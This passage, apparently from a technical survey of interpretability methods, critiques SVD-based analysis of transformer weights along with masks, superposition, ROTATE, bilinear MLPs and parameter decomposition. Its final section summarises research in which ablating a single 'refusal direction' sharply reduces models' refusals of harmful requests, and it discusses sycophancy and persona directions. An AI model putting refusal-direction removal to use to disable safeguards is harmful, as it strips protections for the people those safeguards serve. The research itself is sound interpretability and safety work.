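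Later layers can also compensate when a component is removed. GPT-2 small has attention heads, known as backup name movers, that copy a name into the answer when the heads that usually do so are missing. If a component directly contributes 1.2 logits and later layers restore 0.9 after it is removed, the total effect is only 0.3. Researchers can detect this compensation by comparing the direct and total effects, or by holding the later layers at their original values while removing the component.

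Removing components in groups avoids the problem of redundancy, but it doesn't show which of them matter. LASER's gains, for instance, came from deleting thousands of components at once.

### Detector-effector units in GPT-2

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* introduces Subspace Contribution Analysis, which measures the direct causal contribution of individual singular components of the MLP to the model's predictions. Xue and Andrzejak call each component a detector-effector unit. They report that, in GPT-2 family models, the analysis identified the dominant pathways with "orders-of-magnitude" efficiency gains over methods that train an auxiliary model, while staying faithful to the original weights.

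The auxiliary models are sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. A transcoder is a wider layer trained to imitate an MLP layer, with only a few of its units active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can write to several later layers.

The speed claim is believable. By the operation count given earlier, the SVDs of all 24 MLP matrices in GPT-2 small take about half a second at a trillion operations per second. An SAE or transcoder, by contrast, has to be trained on activations from a large body of text.

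Fidelity to the weights is a weaker advantage than it sounds. The singular components add up exactly to the original matrix, while an SAE or transcoder leaves some error. But for any orthonormal basis b₁, b₂, … of the input space,

W = Σ (W bᵢ) bᵢᵀ

so a random basis also gives detector-effector pairs that reproduce W exactly. The same is true of splitting W_out into its neurons. Exact reconstruction means that an analysis of all the components leaves nothing out, but it gives no reason to prefer the singular vectors over another basis.

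A transcoder unit also spans the MLP layer's nonlinear function, because it reads the residual stream before the layer and writes to it afterwards. A singular component belongs to a single matrix, so explaining what text excites a W_out component means tracing a pattern of neuron values back through hundreds or thousands of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe the same difficulty for SAE features, which typically combine a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Transcoders try to solve this problem, so SVD's speed isn't enough to make it a replacement for them.

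A ranking by direct contribution can also miss components in early layers that matter through their effect on later layers. A fair comparison between the methods would intervene on the same number of units from each, keep the size of the disturbance equal, and measure the total effect. It should include alternatives other than SAEs, because *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) reports that another method, which groups neurons that are active together, steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than SAE features did.

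### Learned masks over singular components

Ahmad and colleagues approached the problem from the other end, by searching for the smallest set of components that preserves what a model does on a task. They worked with GPT-2 small and decomposed its MLP and attention matrices together, with the biases folded in. Each component k received a mask value mₖ between 0 and 1. With x as the input to the matrix on the normal prompt and x′ as its input on an altered prompt with a different answer, the masked matrix outputs

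Σ σₖ [mₖ (vₖ · x) + (1 − mₖ) (vₖ · x′)] uₖ

A component with mₖ = 0 therefore still produces output, but only the output it would have produced for the altered prompt. For the query-key matrices, which determine which positions an attention head attends to, the mask instead shrinks the component.

Training adjusts only the masks. It minimises

KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ Σ mₖ

where p and p_m are the predictions of the original and masked models. The KL divergence is zero when these are identical, and the second term pushes mask values towards zero. The researchers used three tasks:

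- **Indirect object identification:** completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- **Greater-than:** completing "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a number above 14.
- **Gender pronouns:** completing "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

The table shows the results on test prompts. It counts a component as kept if its mask value is above 0.01.

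| Task | Components kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, original → masked | Same prediction as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 79% → 70% | 77% |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not reported | 33% |
| Gender pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 77% → 75% | 86% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the effect on performance as minimal for the pronoun and greater-than tasks. That description fits the pronoun results, but the masked model agreed with the original on only a third of the greater-than prompts. Many numbers are correct answers to those prompts, so a different prediction isn't necessarily wrong, but without an accuracy figure we can't tell how often the different predictions were wrong. On the indirect-object task, the masked model lost nine points of accuracy.

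The sets are also larger than the percentages suggest. Judging by the ranks of its matrices, GPT-2 small has about 37,000 components, roughly half of them in MLP layers. The indirect-object mask keeps about 3,200 and the pronoun mask about 1,200. In a second set of figures, the paper reports that the masks remove 98.7% to 99.5% of directions, but that count includes directions whose singular values were effectively zero before any mask was trained.

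The masks identify components that carry the difference between two prompts, so a component with a low mask value can still influence the answer. For example, the top component of one attention head in layer 11 has a singular value of 22.07, and its token readout includes "herself", "Her" and "She", but its mask value on the pronoun task was nearly zero. Its input coefficient averaged 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women, so using the value from the altered prompt made almost no difference. Setting the component to zero, however, would remove a vector of length about 17 from the head's output on every prompt. The example also shows that a clear label and a large singular value can mislead, since this component has both but doesn't help the model choose between "he" and "she".

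Ahmad and colleagues then intervened on several attention-head components that do distinguish the prompts. They replaced each component's coefficient with its average on prompts about the opposite gender and added the resulting change to the final residual vector. At its natural size, this change flipped 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions on prompts about men to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions on prompts about women to "he". Doubling the change raised these figures to 100% and 67%. Both reached 100% only at five times the natural size, so the paper's claim that the intervention flips pronouns "with perfect accuracy" depends on amplifying the change.

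Because the change enters after the last block, this experiment measures only direct effects. The formula for a logit contribution, including the final normalisation, predicts the outcome without a second run. The experiment shows that these components' direct contributions are large enough to determine many of the model's pronoun predictions, but not how the model would respond if the heads' outputs changed. All the components came from attention heads, so the result provides no causal evidence about MLP components.

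### Units of the model or a sufficient subspace

A mask that preserves a model's behaviour shows that the kept components are sufficient for the task. Ahmad and colleagues go further and treat them as separate subfunctions of the model. The mathematics doesn't support this step. If every mask value is 0 or 1 and K is the set of kept components, the masked matrix computes

W (P x + (I − P) x′), where P = Σ vₖ vₖᵀ over k in K

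The matrix P projects onto the subspace that the kept input directions span, and it's the same for every orthonormal basis of that subspace. We could therefore rotate the kept singular vectors in any way within the subspace, and the masked model would give exactly the same results. If mask values lie between 0 and 1, the results do depend on the individual vectors, but many of the values that Ahmad and colleagues list are close to 0 or 1.

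The singular vectors still limit which subspaces the search can choose. If a task needs far fewer singular components than vectors from other bases, that is evidence in favour of the SVD. In the toy layer from the first section, which basis needs fewer vectors depends on how the prompts differ. If the only relevant difference between two prompts lies along the hidden direction (1, −1), a mask has to keep one singular component but both neurons. If the difference is in the first neuron alone, the mask has to keep one neuron but both singular components.

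A useful control would be to train masks in the same way over neurons and over randomly rotated singular vectors, then compare how many directions each basis needs to reach the same KL divergence. Ahmad and colleagues compared their learned masks only with selecting the largest singular components or selecting components at random. They report that the learned masks did substantially better but give no figures. Even a large improvement over these baselines would show only that training selects well among singular components, because the comparison doesn't test other bases.

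Redundancy is another reason to doubt that the kept components are the whole mechanism. On the greater-than task, one component of an attention head gave its highest score to the year's last two digits on 90.9% of prompts, yet its mask value was only 0.00003. Other components of the same head did the same thing, and the penalty on mask values favours dropping duplicates. A mask trained with a different random seed or λ might keep other duplicates, and repeating the training to check this takes little compute.

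The removed components can also cancel each other's effects. Suppose one adds 1.2 logits to the answer and another subtracts 1.2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so the mask passes, although removing either one alone would change the odds by a factor of 3.3. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes methods for decomposing a model's parameters that require unnecessary components to be removable in any combination, not only all together. Researchers could test a finished mask in the same way, by restoring random subsets of the removed components and checking that the predictions stay close to the original model's each time.

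Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the link between singular directions and causally relevant subroutines has no formal justification, and that a mask over fixed singular vectors can only find subspaces aligned with those vectors. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, make a similar criticism of earlier work on attention matrices and try to explain why and when singular vectors align with features. An explanation for attention wouldn't necessarily apply to MLP matrices, where a nonlinear function acts on individual neurons and the model may store more features than there are orthogonal directions.

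## When orthogonal directions are the wrong units

SVD always returns directions that are orthogonal to each other, and never more of them than the matrix's rank. The directions a trained network uses don't have to meet either condition. Interpretability researchers call a direction in activations that represents one thing, such as French text, a "feature". Many of them think language models store more features than they have dimensions, which is known as superposition. This is only possible if the features' directions aren't all orthogonal.

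### Three features in a plane

Take three unit vectors 120° apart in a plane:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose that a matrix detects each of these features and writes it back with strength 1. The matrix is then the sum of three pieces, f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ:

```
| 1  0 |     |  0.25  -0.43 |     | 0.25  0.43 |     | 1.5  0   |
| 0  0 |  +  | -0.43   0.75 |  +  | 0.43  0.75 |  =  | 0    1.5 |
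```

The sum is 1.5 times the identity, so it stretches every vector in the plane equally, and any two perpendicular axes give a valid SVD. Software will return one such pair, which can match at most one of the three features, and only by luck. No method can identify the three features from this matrix alone, because two perpendicular features with strength 1.5 give the same matrix.

In an MLP layer, that information may be in the neurons. If three neurons write f₁, f₂ and f₃, these vectors are the columns of the output matrix. The matrix's two singular values are both √1.5 ≈ 1.22, so its output directions are again arbitrary. Reading the columns one by one finds all three features.

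Unequal strengths break the tie between the singular values, but the singular directions still don't match the features. With strengths 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, the singular values of the square matrix are 1.74 and 1.56. The first singular direction is 15° from the strongest feature, and the second is 15° from the line through the weakest. The second-strongest feature is 45° from both, so a list of singular vectors would not reveal it.

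The limit on the number of directions is more severe in real models. GPT-2 small has a 768-dimensional residual stream, so each of its MLP matrices has at most 768 singular components. The sparse autoencoders that Franco and colleagues used as a source of GPT-2 features have 24,576 directions per layer, or 32 for every dimension. Researchers choose that number, so it isn't a count of the model's features. But if an MLP matrix handles even a tenth as many features separately, SVD has too few components to give each feature its own.

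### When singular values are close

Exact ties are unlikely in a trained matrix, but near ties cause similar trouble. Compare these two matrices:

```
| 1.51  0    |        | 1.50  0.01 |
| 0     1.49 |        | 0.01  1.50 |
```

Both matrices have singular values 1.51 and 1.49, and their corresponding entries differ by at most 0.01. Yet the singular vectors of the first matrix lie along the coordinate axes, and those of the second lie at 45° to them.

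Wedin's theorem, from 1972, limits how far this can go. If a change E turns W into W + E, the angle θ between the old and new top singular vectors satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σ₁(W) − σ₂(W + E))

where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E. In the example the bound is 0.0141/0.02 = 0.707, which is exactly sin 45°. Since σ₂ can't move by more than ‖E‖, we can also write the bound using only the original spectrum:

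sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σ₁ − σ₂ − ‖E‖)

This version gives no guarantee once ‖E‖ reaches half the gap between the two singular values. For a component further down the list, the guarantee depends on the gaps to the singular values on both sides.

The 4,096 × 11,008 random matrix from the section on spectra has weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. Adding a random change E to the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.0003 (1.5% of that), gives ‖E‖ ≈ 0.05. If the matrix also had two strong components with singular values 10 and 8, the top singular vector would turn by at most about 1.5°. But in the bulk of the spectrum, neighbouring singular values are about 0.0006 apart, much less than ‖E‖, so the bound doesn't limit how far individual singular vectors can turn.

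The bound describes the worst case, and random changes usually rotate singular vectors less. If each weight changes by a random amount with standard deviation e, two neighbouring singular vectors with a gap g typically mix by about e/(√2 g) radians, as long as this angle is small. Rounding the example's weights to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, gives e ≈ 0.00003 and an angle of about 2°. The 1.5% change gives about 20° for each nearest neighbour, and more distant neighbours add to the total rotation. Labels for individual directions in the bulk may therefore no longer be accurate after a small amount of further training.

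When several singular vectors have similar singular values, the subspace they span is much more stable than the individual vectors, provided that a clear gap separates their singular values from the rest. In the example with three features, SVD finds the plane but not the individual feature directions within it. The next lines continue the earlier code and test the stability of both the vectors and the subspace.

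```python
with torch.no_grad():
    E = 0.01 * W_down.std() * torch.randn_like(W_down)
    U2 = torch.linalg.svd(W_down + E, full_matrices=False).U
    overlap = (U.T @ U2) ** 2
    single = overlap.max(1).values             # near 1: direction survived
    group = overlap[20:30, 20:30].sum() / 10   # near 1: subspace survived
```

A direction that fails the first test shouldn't get its own label, but its group can be labelled as a whole if the group passes the second test. A direction that passes the first test is well defined but may not be a feature, as in the case of unequal strengths above.

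### When alignment should be expected

In some matrices, singular vectors should match features. Franco and colleagues proved this for attention heads under certain conditions. A head scores a pair of tokens with residual vectors r and s by rᵀΩs, where Ω combines its query and key matrices. They assume that each residual vector is a sum of features, and that the head should attend exactly when feature x₁ is in one token and y₁ in the other. The best possible matrix is then

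Ω = α (Σ_X⁻¹ x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹ y₁)ᵀ

where α is a positive constant, Σ_X is the sum of xxᵀ over all the features x that the first token can contain, and Σ_Y is the same for the second token. This matrix has a single singular component.

If the features spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity, and the singular vectors are exactly x₁ and y₁. The three features at 120° meet this condition, so SVD recovers f₁ perfectly from a head that uses only f₁, but it recovers none of the features from a matrix that uses all three equally. Superposition in the residual stream doesn't prevent SVD from recovering features as long as the matrix uses few of the overlapping ones.

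When the features are uneven, the singular vector detects the feature well but can point in a different direction from it. Suppose the only features are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (1, 1)/√2. Then Σ_X⁻¹x₁ = (1, −1), which is orthogonal to x₂, so it responds to x₁ and ignores x₂, as the head requires. But it is 45° away from x₁, so it is not the model's representation of x₁.

A second theorem limits this error when the features are nearly even. If the unevenness of both feature sets is 0.05 on the paper's scale, the singular vectors are within about 15° of the features. The theorem gives no guarantee above roughly 0.11. Franco and colleagues measured values between 10 and 55 in GPT-2, using sparse autoencoder directions as stand-ins for features, so the theorem doesn't apply there.

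They also trained a head in a ten-dimensional toy model with unevenness up to 50. Alignment remained fairly good, with a mean cosine above 0.75. But the score was the best match among ten singular vectors, and a random direction would score about 0.6. The features the head used were also orthogonal before they stretched the space, which favoured good alignment.

A larger toy model stored 100 features in 50 dimensions, and its head had to recognise 20 pairs of them. All 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors. Training had moved them until they were nearly orthogonal, which was possible because 40 features fit into 50 dimensions. A third theorem explains this movement by showing that, when features can move, a penalty on interference between them favours orthogonal positions. The pairs also had different target strengths, which kept the singular values distinct. When a head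 had more pairs to recognise than dimensions, the strongest pairs kept their own singular vectors, and the weakest pairs all shared the last one.

For real models, the evidence is indirect. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues took attention heads involved in the indirect-object task and split their scores into contributions from singular components. One to four components were typically enough to account for a head's preference for one token over the others. When they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, the contributions were much less concentrated. The learned masks in the previous section lacked this rotated-basis control. The result is good evidence that singular vectors are special in these heads.

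The proofs don't apply to MLP matrices because they depend on a score that is linear in each token's vector. In an MLP, the function f can lead training to arrange features along neurons or small groups of neurons, and SVD ignores this arrangement. An MLP matrix may also handle more features than its rank. If an MLP layer used only a few features and used them strongly, its top input directions might still align with those features, but this would need testing.

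### Cutting the matrix into tiles

Manvi and Tajreen tried to get around the limits of a single SVD by splitting each matrix into blocks of columns, called tiles, and decomposing each tile separately. For W_down in Gemma-2-2B, the default tile covers 512 of the 9,216 neurons. Taking the top two directions from each of the 18 tiles gives up to 36 output directions, which needn't be orthogonal. They compared these with the same number of directions from the SVD of the whole matrix and with the single-neuron columns that have the largest norms.

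The table shows the mean energy lift per direction for W_down. Energy lift is the share of the output's squared length that lies along a direction, beyond the share along a random direction.

| Layer | Tiles | Whole matrix | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.000 |

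The score limits how well orthogonal directions can do, so it can't fairly compare them with the tiles, which appear to do eight times as well as the whole matrix at layer 12. The shares of a vector's squared length along m orthonormal directions add up to at most 1, so their average can't exceed 1/m. With 36 directions, the limit is 0.028, so no orthonormal set could reach the tiles' 0.122, even if it captured the entire output.

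When directions overlap, their shares of the output can add up to more than 100%. For example, 36 copies of a direction that carries 12% of the output score 0.12 on average but capture only 12% in total. At layer 12, the shares for 36 tile directions would add up to about 440%, so many of them must capture the same part of the output. The shares for 36 whole-matrix directions would add up to about 55%, and because these directions are orthogonal, together they capture that much of the output.

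A second experiment suggests the same redundancy. For each token, Manvi and Tajreen picked the eight most useful tile directions and measured how much of the output these reconstructed compared with a random set. At layer 12, the advantage over the random set was 0.482 with one direction per tile and 0.485 with sixteen. A fair test of tiling would compare how much of the output each of the two sets of 36 directions captures as a whole.

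The thresholds were too low to catch this problem. Tiles had to beat random directions by only 0.005, so even the 0.013 margin at layer 25 passed. All 182 combinations of layer and matrix type passed, but with such low thresholds and a search over tile sizes, this is weak evidence that tiles find better units.

Tiling also makes the output directions depend on the arbitrary order of the neurons, because that order determines which neurons share a tile. The SVD of the whole matrix gives the same output directions in any order. Shuffling the neurons and repeating the tiled analysis would show which directions depend on the order.

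### Splitting neurons with the vocabulary

ROTATE, the method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, starts from single neurons and adds information from the unembedding. It looks for directions near a neuron's weight vector w whose token scores have the high kurtosis that Avrahamy and colleagues had found in single-concept neurons. To do this, it reflects w into a new vector v of the same length and adjusts the reflection to minimise

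−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first part rewards a sharply peaked token list, and the second keeps v close to w. ROTATE then hides the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times per weight vector, so it can find far more directions than the matrix's rank. ROTATE needs no text, and it is unaffected by the arbitrary scales of neurons in gated models because kurtosis and cosine don't depend on a vector's length.

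To test the directions, which they call channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each channel of a gate vector, then write 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A description passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the fitting texts. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% passed, compared with 49% for the better of two versions based on sparse autoencoder features and 25% for random descriptions. In layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the figures were 46%, 34% and 17%. The model based its descriptions on texts that excite the channel as well as on the channel's tokens, so this stage did use data.

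Four runs from different random starts on 50 neurons also gave similar channels, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.9 after matching. This stability is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a neuron uses its channels separately.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. In one test, removing the channel that best matched an input brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing other channels hardly changed it. Choosing the best match for each input partly guarantees this result. In a sample of 20 neurons, the channels' top tokens had a median rank of 122,302 among the 256,000 token scores of the original gate vector. Avrahamy and colleagues take this to show that ROTATE finds tokens a direct readout would miss, but it also means that a typical one of these tokens gets only about an average score from the original vector. Because the search selects for peaked token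 lists, a clear list is not evidence by itself. Running ROTATE on random vectors would show how many clear lists the search produces by chance.

ROTATE can't find directions that have no connection to the vocabulary, such as those that track a word's position or regulate the model's confidence. It also takes much more compute than SVD. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes about 6.7 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU.

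### An MLP with an exact decomposition

Another approach changes the architecture. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied gated MLPs without the function f, in which each neuron simply multiplies two dot products. The amount that such a layer writes along a chosen output direction u is

u · MLP(x) = xᵀQx

For neuron j, let g_j be its gate row, a_j its value row and b_j its output column. Then Q is the sum over neurons of (u · b_j) g_j a_jᵀ. Only the symmetric part of Q affects the result, and it has an eigendecomposition with orthonormal vectors qᵢ:

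u · MLP(x) = Σ λᵢ (qᵢ · x)²

This eigendecomposition describes the whole layer exactly, whereas SVD describes one weight matrix at a time. For example, a neuron that multiplies the two coordinates of x has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalues ½ and −½. Neuron scales cancel in Q, and the sign of qᵢ doesn't matter because qᵢ·x is squared. If no output direction u has been chosen, the researchers can flatten all the pairwise interactions into one large matrix and use its SVD to find output directions.

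In small classifiers of handwritten digits, the most important eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Eckart and Young asked for this kind of agreement between independent decompositions. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit preserved almost all the accuracy. In a language model, Pearce and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders as the input and output directions, and found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

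The method only works on models with bilinear layers, so it can't analyse existing SwiGLU models such as Llama or Qwen. In the paper's comparison, bilinear layers reached the same loss as standard layers when trained for the same time, and a slightly worse loss when trained on the same amount of data. The method also doesn't remove the problem of superposition. If three features at 120° to one another each add (f_k · x)² to the same output, Q is again 1.5 times the identity. But each output has its own eigenvectors, so features that affect different outputs can overlap without getting mixed up.

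### Learning the components from the model's behaviour

Parameter decomposition comes closest to SVD in form. It also writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, but it learns the pieces by running the model. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), made every component as large as the whole model. It worked only on toy models and for a narrow range of settings, according to Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their replacement, SPD, uses

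W ≈ Σ p_c q_cᵀ

where the vectors q_c needn't be orthogonal, nor the p_c, and there may be more pieces than the matrix's rank. For each input, a small trained network gives every piece an importance between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and trains the pieces so that the model's output stays the same. A penalty keeps the importances low. A piece with zero importance must therefore be removable wholly or partly, in combination with any others.

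The three features at 120° show why judging a decomposition has to involve the rest of the model. If the input is f₁, the first piece writes f₁, and the other two together write another ½f₁ because their directions overlap with f₁. Removing both of these changes only the length of the output, but removing just one also rotates it by 19°. The three pieces are therefore a good decomposition only if this interference doesn't affect later layers, for example because a ReLU with a negative bias removes small values. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in toy models of this kind.

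*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its version, VPD, adds masks chosen to do as much damage as possible and a penalty on pieces that are important on many inputs. VPD had room for 38,912 pieces across 24 matrices but used only 9,972, with about 205 important at each token. An SVD of the same matrices has 18,432 components, counted from their ranks. The total therefore gives no evidence that this model has more mechanisms than singular components, although individual matrices may still have more pieces than their rank. Being able to use directions that aren't orthogonal may matter more than being able to use many of them.

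VPD's pieces don't yet reproduce the model well. Keeping only the pieces with non-zero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A search for the most harmful mask produced a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such masks isn't necessarily desirable, but they describe the decomposition as not at all robust at 160 steps.

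VPD had a better trade-off between the number of active units and the loss than transcoders when each method used its standard training objective. This advantage disappeared with matched objectives, though VPD was less specialised to the objective it had trained on. Some VPD runs also produced pieces with two unrelated functions, one for inputs along q_c and another for inputs along −q_c. Singular components can have the same problem, so it's worth labelling both directions of a learned piece too.

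The methods differ most in what they require beyond a single weight matrix:

| Method | Also needs | More directions than the rank? | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiled SVD | a tile size | yes | Gemma-2-2B |
| ROTATE | the unembedding | yes | Gemma-2-2B-it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Bilinear eigenvectors | a bilinear MLP, and usually output directions | yes, over several outputs | image classifiers and language models |
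| VPD | training on text | yes | a 67-million-parameter language model |

ROTATE is the most practical of these methods for a large gated model that someone else has trained, if the question is about words. SVD is still useful for finding strong subspaces, and the neurons' own vectors or ROTATE's channels can serve as candidate features within them.

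## Comparing singular vectors with behavioural directions in activations

A researcher who already has a direction for a behaviour can use a few lines of code to measure how strongly an MLP layer reads or writes that direction. It is much harder to tell whether an overlap is meaningful or coincidental, because directions in real activations overlap with each other far more than random directions do.

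### How researchers find refusal and persona directions

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference between the mean residual vectors for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and at each template token between the user's request and the model's answer. They tested these candidate directions on further requests and picked the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else. Removing this direction from the residual stream sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one to list the health benefits of yoga.

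Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) described two of them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and a separate one for refusal at the template tokens that follow. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, although steering with any of them had similar effects. For reasoning models, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) extracted one direction from the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning trace. An overlap with "the refusal direction" therefore means little unless we know which prompts, layer and token positions the direction came from.

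Persona vectors are directions for character traits, introduced in the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors* by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), that paper covered evil, sycophancy, hallucination and four other traits in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used it to find a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. The model answered the same questions under instructions that encouraged or discouraged altruism, and a second model rated each answer's altruism from 0 to 100. The researchers kept the pairs in which the encouraged answer scored at least 50 and the other less than 50. They averaged the residual vectors over all tokens of each answer, then averaged the differences between the paired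 answers.

A refusal direction found with Arditi and colleagues' method comes from activations at tokens before the answer, while a persona vector usually comes from activations at the answer's tokens. Any activations used alongside one of these directions should come from the same token positions as that direction.

The measured cosine between a singular vector and a behavioural direction also depends on how many examples were used to estimate the direction. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as admitting and hiding an error, from stories written by language models. A vector made from eight stories on each side separated new stories well, but two vectors for the same pair made from separate sets of eight had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine was 0.91 to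 0.93. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, each estimate's cosine with the true direction is the square root of these figures, or about 0.65 with eight stories and 0.96 with 128. A singular vector that matched the true direction exactly would therefore have a cosine of only about 0.65 with an estimate made from eight stories.

### Measuring the overlap

Let d be a behavioural direction scaled to length 1. The first step is to calculate its cosine, uᵢ · d, with each output direction uᵢ of W_out. The sign of uᵢ is arbitrary, so only the absolute value of the cosine matters.

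The second step is to add up the squared cosines for the top k directions. If U_k is the matrix with those directions as its columns, the sum is

‖U_kᵀ d‖² = (u₁ · d)² + … + (u_k · d)²

This is the share of d's squared length that lies inside the top k directions. The share rises with k and reaches 100% when the output directions span the whole stream, so it is best to fix k in advance or report the share for every k.

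The share treats all k directions alike and ignores the rest. The third measure, the write gain ‖W_outᵀ d‖, includes every component at its actual strength:

‖W_outᵀ d‖² = Σ σᵢ² (uᵢ · d)²

Entry j of W_outᵀ d is how much neuron j writes along d per unit of activation. The write gain is the most that any hidden vector of length 1 can write along d.

For the toy output matrix from the first section and d = (0, 1), W_outᵀ d is (4, 5), whose squared length is 41. The cosines of d with u₁ and u₂ are 0.95 and −0.32, so 90% of d's squared length lies along u₁ and 10% along u₂. The two components contribute 45 × 0.9 = 40.5 and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which add up to 41. A squared gain is easier to judge against its average over all directions, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the width of the stream, or 50/2 = 25 in this example.

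The input matrices show how strongly a layer reads the direction d. In a gated layer, this read gain has two parts, ‖W_gate d‖ and ‖W_up d‖, with the normalisation gain folded into both matrices. The sign of each entry of W_gate d shows whether that neuron's gate opens (positive) or closes (negative) as the activation's component along d grows. To measure reading, d should be taken from the residual stream just before the MLP, but to measure writing it should be taken from after the MLP, because a layer can't have helped to create a direction measured before it.

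The next table gives chance levels for a random d in a stream of 4,096 dimensions.

| Measure | Typical value for a random d |
|---|---|
| Size of one cosine | 0.012 |
| Largest of 20 cosines | 0.03 |
| Largest of 4,096 cosines (a full basis) | 0.06 |
| Largest of 131,072 cosines (32 layers) | 0.07 |
| Share inside 20 directions | 0.5% |

The share averages 20/4,096 and exceeds 0.77% about one time in twenty. We would expect a cosine of 0.06 from the best match in a full basis, but it would be unusually large for a singular vector chosen in advance.

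### Controls for real activations

These chance levels are far too low a baseline for directions in real activations. Scherbakov and colleagues stacked their 1,036 concept vectors from layer 25 of Qwen3-8B into a matrix and took its SVD. Six directions accounted for 64% of the vectors' total squared length, although the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The researchers interpreted the strongest direction as valence, roughly good against bad, and others as order and authenticity. The median concept vector had about two thirds of its squared length in the span of these six directions, compared with an expected 0.15% for a random vector.

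Suppose the top 20 output directions of an MLP layer spanned those six. A refusal direction could then have a share of 65%, 130 times the chance level, but so could directions for warmth or honesty. The first control is therefore to calculate the same measures for many unrelated concepts and see where the behaviour ranks among them. Scherbakov and colleagues have published their stories, so other researchers can use them to extract the vectors from the model they are studying.

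A second control uses random vectors with the same covariance as the activations. These can be calculated as C_x^{1/2} z, where C_x is the covariance matrix of the residual vectors and z is a vector of independent random numbers. A randomly weighted sum of centred residual vectors has the same covariance and doesn't require calculating the matrix root. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used a related control for steering, shuffling the labels before subtracting the means. But if the behaviour strongly separates the two groups, the shuffled directions will still contain some of d. Shuffling within each group avoids this.

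Covariance matching suits directions computed from differences in means, but it can mislead for trained directions. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained steering vectors by gradient descent and measured how much of them lay in the top 10% of the activations' principal directions. The share was 1–2%, compared with 10% for a random vector. Covariance-matched vectors would have a share far above 10%, so they would be the wrong baseline. Steering vectors trained the same way for other behaviours are a better comparison.

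A third control is to repeat the comparison in other layers. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared the top singular vectors of neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B. The mean cosine was 0.70 for the output directions of W_down, 0.80 for the input directions of W_gate and 0.61 for those of W_up. So if d overlaps with one layer's top output direction, it will often overlap with the next layer's too, and the overlap doesn't show that either layer has a special role.

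A behavioural direction can change quickly with depth. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed 17 types of concept through 29 models and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the layers in which it forms. The mean cosine similarity was only 0.285, so a direction from one layer is a poor guide to what a distant layer reads or writes. Different behaviours can also share a direction in early layers. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 and then diverged. A singular vector's overlap with the sycophancy direction in those layers therefore can't show that the matrix is involved in sycophancy rather than genuine agreement.

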